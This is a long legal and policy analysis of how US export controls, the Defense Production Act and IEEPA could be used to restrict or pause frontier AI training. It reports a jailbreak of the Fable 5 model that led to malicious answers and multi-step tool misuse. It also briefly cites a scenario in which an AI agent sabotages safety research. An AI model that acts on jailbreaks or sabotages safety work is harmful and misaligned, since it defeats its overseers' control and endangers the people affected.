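The argument for acting quickly is that a government can't take back a capability after it has spread. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, takes this argument seriously but criticizes how officials made the decision. If they wait for proof that a model gives attackers something new, it may come too late. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* similarly argues for stopping access first and settling the technical dispute afterwards.

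There was some evidence of danger beyond the Amazon report. On the day of Fable 5's release, the head of the team that attacks models at Britain's AI Security Institute said his team had found a jailbreak within a few hours. The jailbreak got the model to give malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the team could sometimes get it to carry out several malicious steps with software tools. Anthropic had also spent months telling the public how dangerous the underlying model could be. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release."

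Anthropic says the Amazon jailbreak revealed nothing special. When it repeated the work, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong incentive to play the problem down. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed its position in an open letter, and the government hasn't published results that contradict it.

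Kessler told the House that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing office. According to Anthropic, CAISI has since tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own testers thought well of the protections that its secretary had found inadequate, though safeguards can be strong overall and still have a serious weakness.

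Hoefer describes two tests that a government could use. Under the first, it would control a model only if the model let attackers do something they couldn't already do by other means. Anthropic relied on this test in its defence. The evidence so far suggests that Fable 5 mostly didn't give attackers new abilities, and that the order achieved little. Under the second test, the government would control any model with a sufficiently dangerous capability, even if attackers could get that capability elsewhere. Fable 5 might well meet that standard, but so would most frontier models. Hoefer found it hard to tell which test officials were applying, because they decided in private and the facts were in dispute. An official who wanted to slow the whole industry would have to use the second test, because under the first, each lab could argue that its competitors' models already offered the same capabilities.

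The government does not seem to have applied its test evenly, whichever one it used. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. Many observers suspected that the order was a punishment, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting. There is no proof of that, but Commerce kept its reasons private, so outsiders have no good way to tell whether the decision was based on security or politics.

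The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes rules to fix this. The government would have to publish its criteria, make a written finding of broad and ongoing harm, and send that finding to the responsible committees in Congress within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The June order lasted less than 30 days, so the limit wouldn't have shortened it, but a written finding would have given Anthropic something specific to contest. The limit would seriously constrain a longer slowdown, because a year-long order would need about a dozen renewals, each with new evidence.

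The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to export controls as a tool, arguing that they work only where goods pass through physical chokepoints. This is a good argument against trying to control weights that anyone can download, but a weaker one against restricting a model like Fable 5, which runs on servers that Anthropic controls and which the company switched off in an evening.

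The order has affected labs other than Anthropic. Kessler told lawmakers that labs now know his bureau can restrict the spread of their models if they stay out of the administration's voluntary review. On the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released its next models, the GPT-5.6 family, only to selected partners, at the government's request.

### How far the tool reaches training

A training run in an American data centre, carried out by American staff, exports nothing, so an is-informed letter can't stop it.

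A letter from Commerce can shut a lab's foreign employees out of the work. Rozenshtein calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, and some foreign researchers at labs use them directly. The deemed export rule also covers source code. So a letter about a model still in training could presumably bar foreign staff from the weights and perhaps from controlled training code. The legal case for this would be stronger than the case for cutting off foreign customers, who receive neither the weights nor the code.

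How much this would slow the lab depends on how many of its key researchers are foreign nationals without permanent residency, and how quickly others could take over their work. Rozenshtein warns that such an order could also keep out some of the people needed to fix the security problem that prompted it. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, predicted that the June order would push Chinese-born researchers to leave American labs and return to China. That would work against a plan like Greenblatt's Plan B, which depends on keeping China at least a year behind.

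Commerce has some power over what Americans do even when no controlled item is involved. BIS's 2021 rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, requires US persons to get licences for specific activities connected with foreign military-intelligence uses and users. The rule could stop an American from helping a Chinese intelligence agency train a model, but it doesn't appear to cover an American lab training a model for itself.

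Anthropic's experience in June fits this reading. Lutnick's order named two finished models, and Anthropic trained its new classifier while they were offline. None of the commitments that the company or the government has described would limit future training runs or American employees' use of unreleased models. Anthropic could also have switched chips from serving Fable 5 to research, though it hasn't said whether it did.

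A long suspension could still slow training indirectly, by cutting the revenue and investment that pay for the next run. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, suggested on the night of the order that people worried about AI's risks to humanity might welcome the order because it would slow development. The suspension was too short to show whether it would slow training. A lab with large cash reserves could probably keep training through a suspension of several months, and it might have a better model ready when the suspension ended.

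Nothing in the June procedure limits Commerce to one company, so it could send similar letters to all the frontier labs at once, provided that it made a finding of risk for each lab's exports. That would partly solve the problem of slowing a leader while its American rivals catch up, but only in the race to release models, because the labs' American employees could keep training and using new models in private.

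## Limiting training runs with the Defense Production Act

Unlike export controls, the Defense Production Act (DPA) governs what companies do inside the country, so it might apply to a training run in an American data center. Congress passed it during the Korean War to ensure that industry could supply the military. Three of its original seven titles remain in force. They let the president prioritize defense contracts and direct where resources go (Title I), pay companies to expand production (Title III), and demand information and approve agreements between competitors (Title VII).

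The president can use Title I without declaring an emergency. Congress has also widened the Act's definition of "national defense" well beyond the armed forces, and according to Bullock and colleagues it now includes energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that the Act was due to expire in December 2026. Congress amended it on September 2, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Defense Production Act of 1950*, so anyone drafting an order would need to check older editions of the code against the amended text.

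### Putting defense work ahead of training

Section 4511 of the U.S. Code (2023) contains both of Title I's main powers. The better-known one is the rated order, which lets the president make a company perform a contract before any other if he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He can also "require acceptance and performance" by anyone he finds capable of the work, so the company can't just turn the contract down.

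The Commerce Department runs this system for all industries except food, energy, health, civilian transport and water, which other departments handle. Commerce's share presumably includes chips and cloud computing. Officials give a contract one of two ratings, DO or DX. Both take precedence over ordinary contracts, and DX takes precedence over DO.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that agencies regularly use rated orders, even for software and IT services. Rozenshtein considers it well established that the government can use them to be served before other customers when buying a product an AI company already sells. James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the military's appeals court, has suggested using them to get cloud computing in a crisis.

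A rated order is a purchase rather than a command to stop training, but it slows training if it leaves a lab with too little computing power. If the lab rents its cluster, officials could send the order to the cloud company, which would have to put it ahead of its contract with the lab. If the lab owns the cluster, there is no contract for the order to delay, but the lab would still have to free up enough chips to deliver what the government ordered.

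The priority power excludes "contracts of employment", so the president can't use it to direct individual researchers. While they wait for chips for their training run, they could work on a more efficient way to train the model.

### What it would take to delay one run

Suppose a lab plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations on a cluster that delivers 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The run would take about 145 days. If rated orders take 60% of the cluster, the run gets 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and takes about 362 days, or 217 days longer.

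If the cluster has 100,000 chips and each rents for $2 an hour, the whole cluster costs $4.8 million a day.

| Share of cluster taken by rated orders | Length of run | Delay | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 145 days | None | None |
| 20% | 181 days | 36 days | $174 million |
| 40% | 241 days | 96 days | $463 million |
| 60% | 362 days | 217 days | $1.04 billion |
| 80% | 723 days | 579 days | $2.78 billion |

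Under the Defense Production Act, the government can delay the training run only by buying the computing time it would have used, so each day of delay costs a day's rent on the whole cluster. Imposing the same delay on six labs with similar clusters would cost over $6 billion, which Congress would have to appropriate.

Officials couldn't easily pay less than companies normally charge. The U.S. Code's section on liability and discrimination bars companies from charging more for rated orders than for comparable work. But Rozenshtein points out that Commerce's rules normally let a company reject a buyer who won't meet its usual terms of sale or payment. The token payments in *AI 2027* depend on the chief executives having agreed not to fight.

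The government would also need a use for the chip time it bought, which would be about 520 million hours for a 217-day delay. The most plausible use is probably having AI models find and fix vulnerabilities in government and infrastructure software. Protecting critical infrastructure falls within the Act's definition of national defense, and Executive Order 14409 already directs agencies to harden government systems. Officials might struggle to show that this work needs 60% of a particular cluster for a year, especially if the need appeared when the lab's training run began and disappeared when it ended. If they left the chip time idle, it would be hard to argue that the purchase was not a pretext.

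The delays in the table are also upper limits. A rated order requires the lab to put the government's work first, but lets the lab decide what to postpone. The lab could cut back service to free users, delay smaller experiments or rent chips elsewhere, and keep its most important run on schedule. To delay that run, officials would have to buy so much of the lab's total computing power that cutting less valuable work would not free enough for it.

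In November 2026, after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, defense officials reportedly discussed using rated orders to pressure the company. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the officials wanted the board to reinstate him and considered threatening to shift more of Nvidia's production to military projects. An unnamed Pentagon official denied that the discussions happened, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*.

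Rated orders for Nvidia's chips would also slow AI development, but only by leaving fewer for labs' future clusters.

### Directing where chips go

The second power in section 4511 is broader. The president may "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever way, and on whatever conditions, he considers necessary for the national defense. During the Korean War, the government used this power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers.

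Presidents have rarely used it since. Rozenshtein writes that the Trump and Biden administrations both used the Act's broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Bullock and colleagues say the Biden administration never invoked the allocation power, and they find no use of it since the end of the Cold War. Baker suggests that presidents may have avoided it because using such a broadly worded power raises concerns about overreach.

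Bullock and colleagues sketch two ways to turn Title I into a partial licensing system. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that meet the Commerce Department's conditions, or it could order companies that don't meet them to put other work ahead of dangerous frontier models. Rationing new chips would limit future clusters but wouldn't stop a training run on an existing one. Ordering other work could slow a current run, but officials would have to find enough of it.

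Congress restricted the allocation power in 1953. Under section 4511(b), the president can't use it "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless he makes two findings. The first is that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to the national defense. The second is that the government can't otherwise meet its defense needs without disrupting civilian supply enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

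The finding can be very short. On March 18, 2020, five days after declaring the COVID-19 emergency, President Trump found in one sentence that health and medical resources, including protective equipment and ventilators, met the test. He could write a similar sentence about AI chips, but the shortage of masks was obvious, and a lab would demand evidence that the military was short of chips.

If officials targeted a single lab, they could argue that they weren't controlling "general distribution" and so didn't need the finding. But an Energy Department regulation reproduced by FindLaw requires officials to spread allocation orders equitably among suppliers, so that none has to give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. If Commerce had to follow the same principle, it would have trouble singling out one lab, and an order for the whole industry would need the finding.

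Title I also bans hoarding. The U.S. Code's *Hoarding of designated scarce materials* prohibits anyone from accumulating a material "in excess of the reasonable demands of business" once the president designates it as scarce. This could stop a lab from stockpiling chips, but a lab that trains models on its chips is using them for ordinary business.

Officials can't readily use Title I to cut a data centre's electricity. The Act designates energy as a strategic and critical material, but under the same part of the U.S. Code, this designation gives the president no new authority to allocate electricity. Title I has a separate energy power, but its purpose is to maximize domestic supplies.

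### Can a law about production forbid production?

Opponents of President Biden's 2023 AI order objected that the DPA "is about production… not restriction". Their argument is stronger against an order to slow down AI companies than it was against Biden's order, which only required companies to report information.

Congress's statement of purpose supports opponents of using the Act to limit training runs. Section 4502 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code begins with the country's dependence on "the ability of the domestic industrial base to supply materials and services". The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023) likewise describes the Act's purpose as ensuring an industrial base that can provide what national defense needs. In the pandemic, the government used rated orders to speed up production of masks and ventilators. Opponents can argue that if Congress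 had meant to let presidents shut down an industry, it would have written that plainly. The major questions doctrine would also push a court toward that conclusion.

The best reply is that the government can't direct production without restricting some of it. The Act's statement of purpose also includes "the diversion of certain materials and facilities from ordinary use to national defense purposes". When the government sent copper to weapons factories in the 1950s, other factories had to do without it. Even after the 1953 amendment, Title I lets the president divert materials from a civilian market if he makes the required finding.

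The Act also bans hoarding and lets the government block foreign takeovers of American companies, a power it has used to keep Chinese buyers out of semiconductor firms. These provisions support the case for using the Act to limit training runs, since they show that it isn't only about increasing output. But they also show that Congress wrote specific provisions when it wanted to forbid something, and it wrote none for training runs.

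Bullock and colleagues add that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as injection molding. They also cite the Title I coordinating committee's guidance, which allows agencies to use Title I to protect against terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. This is a good argument for requiring a lab to test its model, or even to finish testing before it continues training. It's less convincing as an argument for a year-long halt without any testing.

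The Defense Production Act's text would give the government a good basis for ordering a lab's chips moved to real defense work, but a poor basis for ordering them left idle, because the government wouldn't be diverting them to anything. Its best argument for limiting training runs would probably rely on the Act's words "upon such conditions". It could allocate computing time to a lab on the condition that the lab not use it for training runs above a certain size. A court would have to decide whether the power to attach conditions to scarce resources includes the power to ban a company from using its own equipment in certain ways. Judges who take the major questions doctrine seriously would probably rule that it doesn't, at least for a ban that covered the whole industry.

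Past use of the Act may make courts more suspicious. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. But he objects mainly to subsidies. A company that takes a subsidy has no reason to sue, so this history leaves the limits of Title I largely untested.

### The threat against Anthropic

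In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to gain wider use of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had refused to let the military use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept his terms.

Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth probably had Title I in mind and considers two orders Hegseth might have given. One would have required Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions in its contract. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, while Anthropic could argue that the restrictions were part of the product and that it sold no version without them. Charlie Bullock, the 2024 survey's lead author, thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein gives the government a slight advantage because the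 allocation power is so broad.

The other order would have required Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety training. Rozenshtein thinks this looks much more like a demand for a new product. Commerce's rules normally let a company reject a rated order for something it doesn't supply. Commerce can override that rule, and Bullock and colleagues argue that the president can too, because the limit comes from a regulation, not the Act. Baker doubts that the Act lets the government make companies supply products they don't ordinarily provide. He thinks Congress would have to state such a power clearly.

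The government could reply that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But the FBI had trouble with a similar demand in 2015 and 2016, when it tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The DPA would give the government a stronger case than the FBI had under the All Writs Act, which lets courts fill procedural gaps. Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining violates the First Amendment by making it express values it rejects, and courts haven't settled that question.

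A slowdown order would avoid some of these problems, because the lab wouldn't have to build anything or put its name to a model it disapproved of. But both of Hegseth's possible orders would have given the government a product. An order to stop training would not, and it's hard to see what contract the lab would be performing.

Rozenshtein suspects that Hegseth didn't need to win in court, because a credible threat might be enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. The company had not given in when Rozenshtein wrote, the day after the meeting. Hegseth had also weakened his position by calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the military needs its technology so badly that the government must compel access.

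That September, President Trump claimed more broadly in a social media post that the government already had enormous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, according to Digi24's *Trump acuză o „conspirație bolnavă” împotriva AI*, a Romanian report based on Reuters. Phillips lists the DPA among the laws that Trump thinks could rein in AI threats, and adds that experts warn nobody has tested these laws against frontier models. Trump's statement is evidence that the White House might be willing to try using them, but it doesn't help a court decide whether Title I covers a halt to training.

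### What happens if a lab refuses

Anyone who willfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a frontier lab, and both penalties are far lighter than those under export-control law. A year in prison would still worry an executive, but prosecutors would have to prove the violation was willful.

The government's more useful remedy is an injunction. The president can ask a federal court to order a company to comply, and if he shows a violation, the court "shall" grant an order without making the government post a bond, according to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* and the section that follows it. A lab that ignored the injunction would be in contempt, and a judge can set penalties for contempt that are large enough to matter to the lab. But seeking an injunction would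 also give the lab a chance to argue before the same judge that the slowdown order is illegal, and the government would have to defend it.

Rozenshtein expects a lab to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days, so a training run would stop for at least those few days. The Act makes compliance easier by shielding companies from liability for damages that result from following a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A cloud company that cut off a lab to fill a rated order would therefore have a defense if the lab sued it for breach of contract.

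### Making labs report on their training

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used Title VII to get information from frontier labs. It required companies that were developing or planning to develop powerful "dual-use foundation models" to report on their training and how they secured it, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and how the models performed in red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model misbehave).

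Bullock and colleagues conclude from the order's wording that it relied mainly on section 705 of the DPA, which lets the government gather information. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the requirement as a survey in which companies would tell the government every time they trained a new large language model. The reports were to start in January 2024 (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). By July, the government still had not published any details of what it was asking for.

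Biden's order was an unusual use of section 705 because it required companies to keep reporting indefinitely. Commerce had mostly used the section for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defense, and had last surveyed American AI in 1994. In 1992, President George H.W. Bush complained that even collecting industrial data this way in peacetime would intrude on the people who own and work in American businesses.

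President Trump rescinded the order in 2025, but doing so didn't change section 705, so he or a later president could bring back the reporting duty with a new order. Rozenshtein notes that Biden's use of the DPA also makes it somewhat harder for a lab to argue that the law doesn't cover AI at all. However, it doesn't help the government show that Title I covers an order to halt training.

### Checking that a run has stopped

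Section 705 could be more useful for checking compliance than for slowing a lab down. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including by requiring companies to file reports and keep records, inspecting their "premises or property", and taking sworn testimony. These powers apply to "any person", so officials could question a lab's cloud providers and chip suppliers as well as the lab.

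To check that a lab has halted training, an official could first require it to list every cluster it owns or rents, then compare the list with records from cloud companies and chipmakers. The official could also require the lab to keep logs of every large job on those clusters, and records of electricity use and of checkpoints, the copies of a model that engineers save during training. A new checkpoint dated after the halt would be strong evidence of a violation. Inspectors could visit the data centres, and engineers would have to answer questions under oath.

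The U.S. Code requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry in advance and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. A lab that already shares test results with the government might object that the government has adequate data, although test results wouldn't show whether a training run had stopped. Willful refusal to comply with an inquiry carries the same maximum penalty as disobeying a Title I order, and a court can enforce a subpoena.

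The demands must also be "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the DPA itself. Officials could easily show this if the halt came from a Title I order. If it came from an export-control letter or an order under another statute, they would have to present their inspection as a study of the industry's ability to support national defense. The Act expressly allows such studies, but a lab could object that the government was really enforcing a different law.

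Even a thorough inspection could miss some training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and engineers update it using the ones that score well. Much of the computing goes into producing answers, which is also what a model does when it serves customers, so an inspector who looked only at electricity use might not be able to distinguish training from customer use. Job logs would help, but the lab writes them, and an inspector would need considerable expertise to spot a mislabelled job.

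A lab could also split its training into runs too small for the order to cover, or use a cluster abroad owned by a company that an American subpoena couldn't reach. Researchers could keep improving their algorithms with small experiments, so that the next large run needed less computing power. Officials might learn about some of this work through Section 705, but they couldn't do much about it unless the slowdown order prohibited it.

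The confidentiality rule could also make it harder to prove that labs had stopped. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials can't disclose its information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. But a lab that had stopped might want proof that its rivals had too, and a deal with China would require some way to show Beijing that American labs had stopped.

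### Slowing down by agreement

Labs that agree to slow down together could face an antitrust suit, since competitors generally can't agree to restrict what they produce. Section 708 of the DPA can protect them. Bullock and colleagues suggest labs could use it to agree on a pause or on how fast their training runs may grow. Such an agreement would suit the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", because they think no company can slow down alone.

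The president must first find that there may be a "direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". This step needn't take long. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reports that Trump used the same wording on June 11, 2026, in a memorandum to Hegseth about munitions and supply chains.

The president can delegate the power to arrange an agreement among AI companies only to Senate-confirmed officials. Before talking to the companies, these officials must get the attorney general's approval and consult the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days ahead. They must normally announce each meeting in the Federal Register at least seven days in advance and keep a full transcript. Before the agreement can take effect, the attorney general must find in writing that nothing less harmful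 to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose.

The president can waive the ten-day consultation if an event has degraded or destroyed critical infrastructure and he personally determines that the agreement is necessary. A major cyberattack by an AI system might qualify, but a forecast that one was likely would not.

An agreement lasts five years, and officials can extend it for five more if they repeat the required findings. Five years would cover the one to three years in Greenblatt's Plan B. But the attorney general, or the official in charge, can end the agreement at any time, and the antitrust protection doesn't cover anything the labs do afterward. A new administration could therefore cancel a pause without going to Congress or a court.

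The dispute over production also applies to voluntary agreements. The eCFR's *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* (1981) describes them as a way of "developing preparedness programs and expanding productive capacity and supply". A pause doesn't expand supply, but labs could call it a preparedness program, on the theory that they were using the time to prepare for dangerous AI systems. The statute itself is a little less strict, requiring only that an agreement "help provide for the national defense". The labs' argument would be more convincing if the agreement also included joint safety research or testing.

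A lab that relied on the antitrust defense would have to prove that its actions fell within the approved agreement and that the government had actively supervised the arrangement. The defense therefore wouldn't cover a private side deal between two labs to delay their models. A lab would also lose the defense if an opponent showed that it had acted in order to violate antitrust law.

The biggest weakness of Section 708 is that officials can't make a lab join an agreement, so a lab that stayed out could keep training while its competitors paused. Officials might threaten it with rated orders under Title I, but they would still need a defense use for its chips and money to pay for them.

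## Declaring a national emergency

The Defense Production Act doesn't clearly let the president forbid a company from doing something. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) explicitly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" dealings, but only those that involve foreign property interests. Presidents mostly use it for sanctions, such as freezing a hostile government's assets. According to a count that Bullock and colleagues cite, IEEPA was the sole or main basis for 65 of 71 national emergencies declared since 1976.

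Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 does not require a foreign interest. It might let the president close a data centre outright, although Congress wrote it mainly for radio equipment.

### From declaration to penalty

To use IEEPA, the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", according to the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*. The president can use IEEPA only to deal with that threat, so a new threat needs a new declaration.

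The government can sometimes rely on an earlier declaration instead of making a new one. In 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over malicious hacking from abroad, and President Biden relied on it in 2023 when he ordered checks on cloud companies' foreign customers. If that emergency is still in force, officials who feared that foreign hackers would use a frontier model could rely on it too.

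The president doesn't need Congress's approval to act, but he must consult it beforehand "in every possible instance" and report to it immediately afterward. The report has to explain the threat, the action and any foreign countries involved, and he must send an update every six months.

Under IEEPA, the president can act through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise", which lets him ban a whole category of dealings and have an agency license exceptions. He can also block, or freeze, property, so that the owner keeps it but can't use or sell it. He can confiscate property only if it belongs to foreigners involved in hostilities or an attack against the United States. He therefore can't use IEEPA to take an American lab's chips, although he might be able to freeze them if a foreigner had an interest in them.

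Anyone who willfully violates an IEEPA order faces a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison, the same as under export-control law. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000, before adjustments for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. Renting 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each for a 145-day training run would cost about $696 million. If the president had prohibited that rental contract, the civil penalty for going ahead could be almost $1.4 billion. A lab that trained on its own chips would have no contract price to double, so its executives would probably worry more about prison than about the civil penalty.

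IEEPA also lets the president demand records and sworn reports about the dealings he is regulating. Like the Defense Production Act, it protects people who comply in good faith from lawsuits.

Presidents can keep these orders going for decades by renewing the emergency each year. Chief Justice John Roberts noted in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about tariffs, that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis, more than four decades ago. A slowdown could therefore last ten years if successive presidents wanted to keep it.

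### Why a domestic training run fits badly

Suppose an American lab is training a model on its own chips in Ohio, and officials fear that the model will sabotage safety research, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. IEEPA's main requirements are a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property. An order to stop the run would have trouble meeting either, because Americans are building the system in the United States and an American company owns the chips and the unfinished model.

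The president might be able to get around the first requirement by describing the threat instead as a race with China, or as the danger that foreign spies will steal the model. In the tariff case, the government claimed that courts can't review a president's declaration of emergency at all. The justices didn't need to decide whether that was right, because they ruled against the tariffs on other grounds.

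The second requirement, that the president act only on property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest", is harder to get around, because it limits what he can do after he has declared the emergency. IEEPA lists nine verbs, including "regulate", "compel" and "prohibit", and eleven kinds of dealing, including "use", "transfer" and "importation". Justice Elena Kagan multiplied them to get 99 possible actions. Prohibiting the "use" of chips for training would be one of them, but the government's case for stopping the Ohio run would depend on whether a foreign country or foreign national had any interest in the chips.

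### Foreign investors, customers and thieves

A foreign fund that owns shares in a lab has an interest in those shares, so the president could freeze them or forbid the fund to invest more, which would leave the lab with less money for its next training run. To stop the current run, he would have to claim that the fund also has an interest in the lab's chips and model weights. A shareholder normally owns part of a company but not its equipment. A government lawyer could reply that Congress wrote "any interest", which might be broad enough to include an indirect stake.

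This argument would apply too broadly, because most large American companies have some foreign shareholders. If one foreign share were enough, the president could tell almost any of them how to use its factories, and the foreign-interest requirement would limit very little. The lab could also buy out the investor and ask for the order to be lifted.

The government would have a better case if a foreigner had a direct claim on the hardware. For example, a foreign bank might have lent money against the chips, with a right to seize them if the lab stopped paying, or a foreign company might own the data centre and rent it to the lab. The president could then plausibly forbid anyone from using that property for training. This would only delay the run until the lab found an American lender or moved to another cluster.

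Sales to foreign customers would give the president grounds for a different kind of order. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the president could require American labs to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad, and require foreign companies to meet safety and security standards before selling AI in the United States. The first requirement, like the June export controls on Anthropic's models, would restrict foreign use of a finished model while the lab's American staff continued to train new ones.

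One advantage of IEEPA over export controls is that it more clearly covers selling AI access to foreigners. Under export controls, the Commerce Department had to treat answering a foreigner's query as an export of technology or software, and many lawyers doubt that it is one. IEEPA covers "transactions", and selling a subscription to someone in France is plainly a transaction with a foreigner.

The threat of foreign theft would help the president satisfy the first requirement, since a foreign spy agency trying to steal model weights is a foreign threat. He could sanction the thieves and anyone who bought the weights from them. But a spy agency doesn't gain a property interest in something by wanting to steal it, so the threat of theft wouldn't by itself let the president stop the lab from using its own chips.

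President Biden's 2023 order shows how IEEPA can apply to AI training that genuinely involves foreign actors. A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any deal with a foreign customer that could produce an advanced model capable of malicious hacking. Bullock and colleagues found this much less controversial than the reporting duties that Biden imposed on American labs under the Defense Production Act, partly because the president has greater authority over foreign actors. IEEPA could therefore help officials stop a Chinese company from training a model in an American data centre, but that would not slow the American labs.

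A determined government lawyer would probably combine these arguments, using theft by China as the foreign threat and a lab's foreign investors as the property interest. The lab could reply that the two are unrelated. IEEPA requires the government's action to "deal with" the threat, and if the investor is, say, a Norwegian pension fund, freezing the chips because of the fund's stake does not obviously deal with Chinese spying.

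### The exception for information

Even where there is a foreign interest, IEEPA doesn't let the president restrict, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added this exception in 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from countries under embargo. In 1994 it added CD-ROMs to the list of examples and made clear that the format doesn't matter. According to the conference report for the 1994 law, quoted in *Marland v. Trump*, Congress included "directly or indirectly" to give the exception "a broad scope".

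Judges decided the most important court cases about IEEPA and software on the basis of the exception. In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The Commerce Department then banned app stores from distributing TikTok and other companies from hosting it or carrying its traffic. Two federal judges suspended the bans before they took effect.

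In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), the government argued that its bans regulated deals between businesses, not users. Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the bans' purpose and effect was to reduce the number of American users to zero. Because those users were exchanging films, photographs and news across borders, he concluded that the bans were at least an indirect restriction on informational materials. He also found that they would probably violate a separate exception for personal communications, according to O'Melveny's *Preliminary Injunctions Delay Implementation of Commerce Department Orders Targeting TikTok and WeChat*.

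Judge Beetlestone in Pennsylvania reached a similar conclusion in *Marland*, a suit by TikTok users. She wrote that the government's reading ignored "Congress's deliberate insertion of the word 'indirectly' into IEEPA" (quoted in the American Society of International Law's *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*). According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, she stressed that the bans would stop over 100 million Americans from sharing material with each other and with 600 million users abroad.

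The judges acknowledged that some restrictions affect information too remotely to count. In an earlier case, *Walsh v. Brady*, a man who traded in Cuban posters challenged restrictions on travel to Cuba. An appeals court ruled against him, accepting the government's view that travel was too "tangential" to importing the posters.

The TikTok decisions were preliminary, so the judges only had to find that the challengers were likely to win. But the government lost even though TikTok belonged to a Chinese company, which made the foreign interest easy to show. An American lab could use the same exception and also dispute the foreign interest.

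The statute protects "any information", whoever wrote it, so it probably covers a chatbot's answers to users abroad, although the government could argue that a model writes its own answers while TikTok carries messages between people. A ban on foreign subscriptions would therefore be vulnerable to legal challenge, even if officials wrote it as a ban on payments.

Bullock and colleagues think it is unclear whether the exception covers sending model weights overseas. A lab could argue that weights are data, like the contents of a CD-ROM. The government could argue that nobody reads weights to learn anything, since they make a computer behave in a certain way.

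The exception also doesn't cover some exports controlled under other laws, so the government might still be able to restrict weights. But as of August 2025, the U.S. Code identified those controls by citing sections 4604 and 4605, which belong to an export law older than the Export Control Reform Act. A lab could argue that newer controls on its weights don't remove them from the exception.

None of this would help a lab much if the president ordered it to stop training. Training a model doesn't send information abroad, and a court would probably see the order's effect on future exports as tangential, like the effect of the travel rules in the poster case. The lab would have to rely on the foreign-interest requirement.

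### What the tariff decision means for a training ban

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA doesn't authorize tariffs. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then taxed goods from almost every country, citing the law's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The tariffs stayed in force until the Court decided because lower courts had put their own rulings against them on hold (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

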